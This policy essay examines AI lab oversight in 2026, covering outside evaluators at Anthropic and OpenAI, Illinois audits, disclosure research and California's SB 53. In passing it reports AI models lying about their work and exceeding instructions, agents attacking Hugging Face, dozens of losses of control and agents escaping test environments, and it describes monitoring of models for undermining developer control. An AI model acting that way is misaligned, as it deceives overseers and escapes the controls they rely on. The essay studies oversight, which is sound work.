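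The effect of the legal threat is harder to judge. Bonta announced his formal investigation after OpenAI had made most of its first round of changes, but he had leverage from the start. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, reports that he had helped to clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments. OpenAI's lawyers would have expected his interest in July. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October, while the investigation was under way.

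OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the best evidence of its own judgement. It found the problems in its own tests, and outsiders would probably not have known about them if it had released the model without mentioning them. It dropped the release two days before the subpoena arrived, though after the investigation had begun. But a model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and another incident that autumn would have hurt a company preparing to go public. OpenAI also lost fairly little by shelving the model, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 followed in November.

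## Risk reports, outside auditors and embedded assessors

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its own tests found, and the public has only the company's account of those findings. Labs have begun to let outsiders check such judgements, either by reviewing the written case for a model's safety or by working inside the company. Illinois will also require large developers to hire an auditor. In all of these arrangements, the lab keeps some control over the people who check it.

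### The argument in a risk report

A system card describes one model when the lab releases it, and consists mostly of test results. In a risk report, a lab argues at regular intervals that the danger from its models is acceptable. One section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers the danger that its models could automate scientific research, including research on AI itself. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic argued roughly as follows:

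1. Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields. Anthropic judged this mainly from AI research, the field it understands best, and treated that field as an early warning for the others.
2. This is enough to consider the risk low for now.
3. The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research is therefore very low.
4. It would still be very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices.

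Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so test scores could not support the first step. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months.

### Where the reviewer disagreed

METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. The lowest probability on the staff questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Anthropic also told staff in the questionnaire that it would use their answers to rule a danger level in or out, and described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see". METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers'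 productivity had also made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

METR also thought ruling out full automation was not enough, because progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also given no argument for its assumption that AI research would give an early warning of danger in fields such as biology.

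One objection concerned Anthropic's statement that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Five of the 16 staff had at first given answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them before making the statement. In correspondence with Anthropic, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

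METR (2026) published two reviews in May, one of Anthropic's report as issued and one that allowed for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The second review drops the objection about the missing answer, on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the sentence, but keeps the objections to the survey's design and to the logic. Correcting a sentence takes almost no work, whereas METR's recommendations, which include more respondents, neutral wording and an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", would change how Anthropic gathers evidence.

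The review also came too late to influence the model's release. METR began work on 6 March and finished in late April, when Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field since its release, evidence that was not available on release day. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

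Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future companies to have only the right to redact. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted the review, and by October it had given up the veto.

### What the public could not read

Reviewers who see the private version of a risk report can tell readers how it differs from the public one. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was defensible, because it thought its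 estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version would have been more certain than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

METR staff were by then working inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

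METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions freely and list the important evidence they had to leave out. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

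The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is plausible, because competitors would want details of how a lab speeds up its research. METR also published a finding that worried many people, so the redactions did not hide an unwelcome conclusion. But neither readers nor legislatures can check the estimate.

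METR has sometimes reviewed a company's redactions. When it reviewed an earlier report on the risk that Opus 4.6 could sabotage Anthropic's work, METR (2026) read the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, and assessed whether the cuts and the reasons for them were appropriate. Such reviews give the public a second opinion on what a company withholds, even when the material has to stay secret.

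### Six people at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories it has defined in advance, and it decides which passages fall within them.

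Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the team sound more independent than it is, because a bank examiner works for the state and the bank cannot end the examination. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September, after Anthropic first promised the scheme, that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

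Those ties are a reason for caution, although METR's published work on Anthropic does not seem biased in the company's favour. The lack of authority is a harder objection to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot require it to change anything.

### Four organisations at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a limited task:

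- **Apollo Research**, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate assessment of the systems that monitor its models.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
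- **Goodfire**, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) observes that Goodfire's task is closer to contract work than to an audit. The other three agreements also fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations appear to have permission to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships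 to deepen.

Under Apollo's terms, if an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could tell the public about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

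*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is common in computer security, where publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding about how a company manages its risks.

Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The public would therefore learn nothing from Transluce about unreleased models like some of those used by the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them.

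By early December, Apollo's head of research had complained publicly that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's right to describe the restrictions on its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential, has already been useful, because without it outsiders might have taken the presence of six assessors as proof of a thorough check.

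### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit, which a lab cannot cancel if it dislikes the results. The Act calls it "an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, the public gets an outline and a redacted report within 30 days, and the audit also goes to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

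The ban on financial interests presumably stops an auditor from owning the company's shares, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient. The radio station Rewind 93.5 reported that legislators amended the audit provisions partly to address concerns from Anthropic and others. The amendments covered auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information.

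| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff | The Act sets rules on access |
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | A defined task for each organisation | Compliance with the framework duties |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment; Anthropic supplied computing | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing | The developer |
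| Redaction | Anthropic, within set categories | OpenAI can request it | The public version is redacted |
| Blocking or delaying publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can seek time to fix problems first | Publication due within 30 days |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its own auditor. The state required certain industrial plants to have yearly pollution audits. Plants hired the auditors themselves, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient rival.

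The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the rest with the old one. Under the new system, the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

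Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit.

Emissions from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, accounted for most of the fall. This is strong evidence of a change in conduct, because plants were assigned to the new system at random and the researchers measured emissions themselves. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

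### Which features the AI arrangements share

In all of the AI arrangements, labs choose their checkers instead of having them assigned at random, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff. The Illinois audit, in which the company hires and pays the auditor, closely resembles Gujarat's old system.

METR and Transluce avoid part of the problem by refusing payment, but they still depend on the lab for access. An evaluator who offends a lab may lose that access, much as an honest auditor in Gujarat could lose a client. A central pool for auditors' fees would not be hard to create, since Illinois already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of running its Act and could collect auditors' fees in the same way. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

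Nobody repeats the checkers' measurements either. METR checked Anthropic's own claims when it reviewed the staff survey, and it found an error. But when METR produces the estimate itself, as it did in November, Anthropic's redactions prevent anyone else from checking it. A regulator could do that by examining the full evidence for a sample of assessments and working out the conclusions again.

Repeat measurements would also be less conclusive than they were in Gujarat. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney on the same day should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3, and staff at both organisations were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence. An evaluator with that much room for judgement can favour the lab without reporting anything false.

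The reports in Gujarat also went to a regulator that could penalise a plant. Among the AI arrangements, only the Illinois audit clearly works this way, since the Attorney General receives the results and can seek fines. METR's findings about Anthropic go to the public and the company, and any further pressure has to come from them.

### Auditing a weak framework

Gujarat's auditors checked plants against a limit the state had set, whereas an Illinois auditor will check a lab against the lab's own framework, in which the lab may promise only "appropriate" safeguards. A clean audit may then be worse than no audit, because it could satisfy people who would otherwise have pushed for stricter rules, much as unused executive incentive plans satisfied investors. This would be a case of means–ends decoupling.

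Inspection can also produce the evidence needed to improve standards. Before METR looked at Anthropic's survey, few people outside the company could have known that the lowest option was "less than 50%". METR recommended adding a "less than 1%" option, which could now become a rule for any lab that relies on staff surveys. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Repeated assessments of several labs could help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

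This defence works only if auditors report both what they checked and what they could not check. An auditor in Illinois could report that a promise is too vague to test, and legislators would then know which words to replace. Auditors are less likely to report this if they know the lab can hire somebody else next year.

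## What separates the cases, and what they predict for AI labs

Mines seem to have become safer after their owners had to put safety records in financial reports, but British companies that had to publish their tax strategies kept paying about as much tax as before. Researchers who have compared disclosure rules across industries explain such differences mostly by who reads the information and what those readers can do about it.

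### From disclosure to conduct

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe disclosure as a cycle with six steps:

1. A government requires companies to disclose something.
2. The companies publish information that outsiders did not have.
3. Readers notice it and weigh it up.
4. Some readers act differently.
5. The companies notice.
6. The companies change their conduct.

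A car buyer who learns from a safety rating that one model rolls over easily may choose another, and the manufacturer may redesign the car when its sales fall. This doesn't happen if buyers never see the rating, if they have no real alternative, or if the manufacturer blames the lost sales on a rival's advertising. Even a manufacturer that understands the problem may need three or four years to design a new car.

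Companies sometimes act before disclosure begins. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution almost a year before their first figures came out, because managers could predict how people would react. AI labs that published safety frameworks before 2026 may also have been anticipating regulation, which makes it harder to say when a law's influence began.

Fung and colleagues distinguish a rule that has effects from one that achieves its aim. The confidential tax reports led multinationals to move staff and buildings to low-tax countries, but this did little for the countries that had hoped to collect more tax.

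American rules on disclosing medical errors have done worse. Telling a hospital's error from bad luck takes investigation and expert judgement, most patients ignore published error records, and mistakes usually happen when few people are present. The same problems would arise with a loss of control inside an AI lab, where the only witnesses may be a few engineers or another AI system.

Mortgage disclosure is a more hopeful case. American banks have had to report their mortgage lending since 1975, and the figures now cover race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Campaigners used them to press banks to lend more to minorities and poorer areas. Regulators, whose approval banks needed for mergers, also considered the figures when deciding whether to give it. Fung and colleagues rate this rule as highly effective, although regulators tightened enforcement against discrimination over the same period.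 The same researchers gave restaurant grades an equal rating, based on the fall in illness that later research questioned.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) looked at eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* and concluded that disclosure rules are often ineffective or even counterproductive. In their review *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (2019, revised 2021), Christensen, Hail and Leuz expect disclosure to reduce the harm that companies do to others under three conditions. The rules must be specific and well enforced, so that poor performers have to reveal their results. Those companies must not already be revealing them voluntarily. And the people who could put pressure on companies must understand the information well enough to use it.

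Companies often fail to report bad news when enforcement is weak. The review cites one study in which American companies left out 72% of the environmental penalties they should have disclosed to investors. In another, a small group of energy and mining companies did not properly discuss 90% of their significant negative events, such as major spills.

Comparison with rivals can change what companies do even without pressure from customers. After the United States made thousands of factories report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2010, those whose figures had previously been largely unavailable cut emissions by 7.9%, apparently because managers could now see how they compared with others. British companies under a similar rule cut emissions by 14% to 18% more than companies outside it, and their production costs rose by 9%.

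### Five conditions across twelve cases

These accounts and the earlier cases suggest five conditions that could help disclosure to change conduct:

- **Comparable figures:** readers can set one company or country against another, which is hard to do with prose.
- **A reader able to act:** someone who sees a bad result can impose a cost, for example by starting an audit or a campaign.
- **An outside check:** someone other than the discloser produces or verifies the facts.
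- **A high cost of being caught:** the fine, tax bill or lost business is large compared with the cost of changing.
- **An outside yardstick:** someone else sets the standard that separates a good result from a bad one.

| Case | Comparable figures | Reader able to act | Outside check | High cost of being caught | Outside yardstick | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Unclear |
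| Laws on extraction payments | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Banks' public tax tables | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Probably, a little |
| Confidential tax reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not as hoped |
| British tax strategies | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Risk factors | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Not measured |
| Conflict minerals | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Purchasing did; violence did not fall |
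| Mine safety records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Fracking | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Probably |
| Press releases about workplace fines | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unproven |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes, but less than recorded |

Disclosure changed conduct most clearly where readers got figures or specific facts they could act on. An outside benchmark seems to help less than one might expect, since extraction payments rose and recorded pollution fell without one.

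Several cases fit the pattern badly. Restaurant grades meet all five conditions, yet researchers cannot show that the grades reduced illness. Fracking disclosure lacks both a check and a standard for comparison, but rivers became cleaner. The conflict minerals rule is weak on every condition, but companies still shifted towards audited smelters. The extractive industries initiative has independent checks and good figures, but the people best placed to act on them are often officials of the government under scrutiny.

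The marks are judgements made with the outcomes already known, which makes it easy to find the conditions in cases where conduct changed. Twelve cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions that tend to occur together. The table gives reasonable grounds for predictions about AI labs, but it does not prove which condition matters most.

### Predictions for each duty in SB 53

California's legislators weakened several of these conditions before they passed SB 53. The Assembly's committee analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took assessments of internal models out of the public documents and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

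| Duty | Predicted response | Evidence by December 2026 | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Binding promises become vaguer and more procedural | OpenAI and Anthropic keep their more detailed promises in separate policies; xAI dropped its numerical honesty limit | Several labs add numerical limits to binding frameworks, and one delays a release because a model exceeded a limit |
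| Publish a report with each model | Reports appear on time but omit awkward comparisons | OpenAI's system cards left out its new risk tiers | Labs run the same tests in the same way and announce the pass marks in advance |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | General statements that officials cannot compare | None is public | Officials obtain comparable figures, or a lab changes a practice after they question its summary |
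| Report critical safety incidents | Few reports, with borderline cases treated as exempt | The state decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify | The January 2027 summary lists several incidents in which nobody was hurt |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Labs make fewer specific claims and hedge more | California is suing OpenAI over its safety assurances, apparently under other laws | Labs' safety claims become more specific after the lawsuit |
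| Protect staff who report dangers | Few staff go to the state | There seems to be no public case that began this way | Staff reports regularly lead to investigations |

The duty to publish a framework resembles the British duty to publish a tax strategy, except that California can fine a lab for breaking its framework, which makes precise promises riskier. The prediction therefore covers only binding documents, not everything a lab does. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August because of its older Preparedness Framework, so a policy can affect conduct even if the company's legal document stays vague.

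The duty to report incidents could be the earliest test. If labs interpret the threshold as narrowly as the state did in July, the first summary will list almost no incidents. A long list of near misses would show that labs report more than this account predicts.

Of the disclosure duties, the summaries of internal risk would be the easiest for officials to strengthen. They lack the standard figures that make confidential tax reports useful, but the Office of Emergency Services could ask labs to volunteer a few, such as how many agents escaped their test environments and how long staff took to notice.

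Researchers have no comparison group of labs that the disclosure rules don't cover, but they could compare how each lab responds to different disclosure duties. If the conditions matter, a lab should give fuller and more consistent information when a regulator specifies the figures and can check them than when the lab writes its own summary for the public.

### What a $1 million fine can enforce

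SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The leading labs have far more revenue than that, and Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that the fine may be trivial for them.

For a lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue, roughly what the largest have reached, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.002% of revenue, or about ten minutes of sales. The $10 million in the earlier draft would have been less than two hours of sales. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's.

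Suppose that making such a lab's new model safer would take two months and cost $500 million, or 1% of a year's revenue. If the lab has a 20% chance of being caught after skipping the work, it gains financially by doing the work only if being caught would cost it more than $2.5 billion in total. The fine would be 0.04% of that, and damage to the lab's reputation would have to account for nearly all the rest. If the chance of being caught were 50%, the necessary loss would fall to $1 billion.

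Paperwork costs less than safeguards. If adding a missing section to a system card takes $50,000 of staff time, a 5% chance of a $1 million fine is enough to make it worthwhile. The penalty can therefore make labs publish documents but not pay for expensive safeguards, so they are likely to comply in form only. Even so, OpenAI left its risk tiers out of three system cards.

A court could count one failure as many violations, and the state can use other laws. In September, *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reported that the Attorney General's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But investigations are expensive, and one had already used $400,000 worth of AI processing, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. At $400,000, the processing for a single investigation would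 cost 40% of the maximum fine, not counting the investigators' pay.

### How AI labs differ from mines and banks

There are few frontier labs, so a small team of officials could read every framework and notice any changes. Labs also watch each other closely, and the greenhouse gas results suggest that this could push weaker labs to improve. But it could also lead them to settle on the same undemanding wording, much as companies' risk factor disclosures came to resemble those of others in their industry.

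Labs' safety disclosures have unusually expert readers. Fung, Graham and Weil insisted that disclosure must serve ordinary citizens, but few citizens will study a system card. Watchdogs do study them, and they noticed xAI's broken honesty limit and OpenAI's missing tiers, but they have nothing the lab needs. A customer who wants a coding assistant has little reason to reject the best one because its maker wrote a poor assessment of biological weapons, since the danger falls mostly on other people. The review by Christensen and colleagues makes a related point about aviation, where regulators set safety rules directly instead of publishing safety data for passengers to judge, because the subject is too complex for disclosure to work as a substitute.

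A lab's staff may be more effective readers of its disclosures than its customers are. Skilled AI researchers can easily find other jobs, which gives them some of the bargaining power that strong unions seem to have given workers near publicly shamed workplaces. Fung and colleagues say that safety officers can use a disclosure requirement to win support for improvements that colleagues had resisted. A researcher who wants more time to test a model could point out that the company must publish the results. But staff who own shares in the lab gain from a successful release, and SB 53 protects only some staff.

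The danger is also much harder to measure than pollution or unpaid tax. Since a record free of catastrophes is weak evidence of safety, labs could publish counts of things that might lead to one, such as escapes, safeguards that failed in trials or code that no person reviewed. These counts would be more useful than general assurances but would need careful interpretation. Journalists who read the Toxics Release Inventory often treated pounds of chemicals as a measure of danger, which encouraged factories to cut weight rather than toxicity and exposure. An AI lab could similarly reduce its count of escapes by running fewer difficult tests.

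Finally, the leading labs disclosed much about safety before any law required it. According to the review by Christensen and colleagues, a duty to disclose does little where poor performers already reveal their results. The labs had published frameworks and system cards, but not necessarily their worst results, so SB 53 could have added more by bringing incidents to light than by requiring another general document. Its incident thresholds are too high to do this. The law may still make it harder for a lab to stop publishing when competition increases, but this benefit would not show up in a comparison of documents from before and after January 2026.

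### Is disclosure a reasonable place to start?

Supporters of SB 53 start from what Ziosi and colleagues, in a Carnegie report, call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They argue that requiring companies to disclose their practices produces evidence for better rules in the meantime, and that an independent check should keep that evidence accurate. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly argues that prescriptive rules cannot keep up with AI and that mandated transparency is the right starting point.

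Recent experience gives this argument some support. A law requiring Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge would have kept labs running them long after the tests could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. The July attack also exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of an incident. Legislators could now fix it, and even OpenAI has asked them to.

However, much of the year's most useful evidence did not come from the Act. Hugging Face revealed the attack, an investigation produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey through a voluntary review. SB 53 contributed most clearly by letting watchdogs compare OpenAI's system cards with the framework it wrote for the law. If the law's main purpose is to generate evidence, its first year was disappointing, although the state has not yet published any incident summary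 and may have learned things from confidential reports.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in a paper that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. It says the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises, and that a company can drop a promise by publishing a new policy. It also points out that a lab that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under the law to reduce it. ARI wants federal agencies to be able to set minimum standards, update definitions and respond to emergencies. It quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

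ARI calls California's law a good first step, but worries that Congress, which can take years to change a law, would make a weak version permanent nationwide. It considered New York's bill a better model because it required reasonable safeguards and barred releases that posed unreasonable risk. New York has since brought its law into line with California's, which suggests that disclosure does not always lead to stricter rules.

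Both sides can cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned. The Carnegie authors adopted "trust but verify", the phrase on which the report bases its principles, and ARI quotes the report's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient". They disagree largely about timing. The Carnegie authors expect California to build up its capacity to verify companies' claims as the law matures, whereas ARI does not want the country to depend on this happening before a serious accident.

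Stanford Law School's analysis is more pessimistic, arguing that disclosure disciplines companies only when it comes with enforcement and performance standards. It notes that financial disclosure failed to prevent the 2008 crash. The crash shows that disclosure is not enough to prevent a disaster, but it doesn't show that disclosure has no effect. Fracking operators, for example, seem to have polluted less under disclosure rules that set no limit on pollution. Stanford's argument is stronger for AI's rarest and worst risks, where preventing a single disastrous release may matter more than modestly improving average conduct.

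Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three fallacies in laws that make companies describe their training data:

- **The specification gap:** the law requires information that cannot serve its stated purpose. A general summary of a dataset, for example, does not tell a writer whether it contains a particular book.
- **The enforcement gap:** the law requires disclosure but nobody can reliably check that it is accurate.
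- **The impact gap:** companies disclose what the law requires, but developers do not behave differently and the public does not understand more.

SB 53 has versions of all three, although the paper is about data, not safety. A lab's description of its approach to risk does not establish how dangerous its model is. No inspector checks the description, and the lab can publish it without changing a release. The enforcement gap is somewhat narrower for public models, because outsiders can run their own safety tests. They cannot test models that only the lab's staff use, or see how well the lab monitors those models.

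Shen and colleagues suggest that governments either require fuller disclosure or support technical methods that verify claims while revealing less. The second approach could suit AI safety, where publishing the details of a dangerous test might help an attacker. An official or assigned auditor could examine the full results and publish only whether the lab passed.

Support for verification is growing. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Under California's SB 813, the state is to certify independent verifiers by 2028, the year Illinois's audits begin. These measures would address ARI's complaint about verification but not the one about standards, because neither state has decided how safe a frontier model must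 be.
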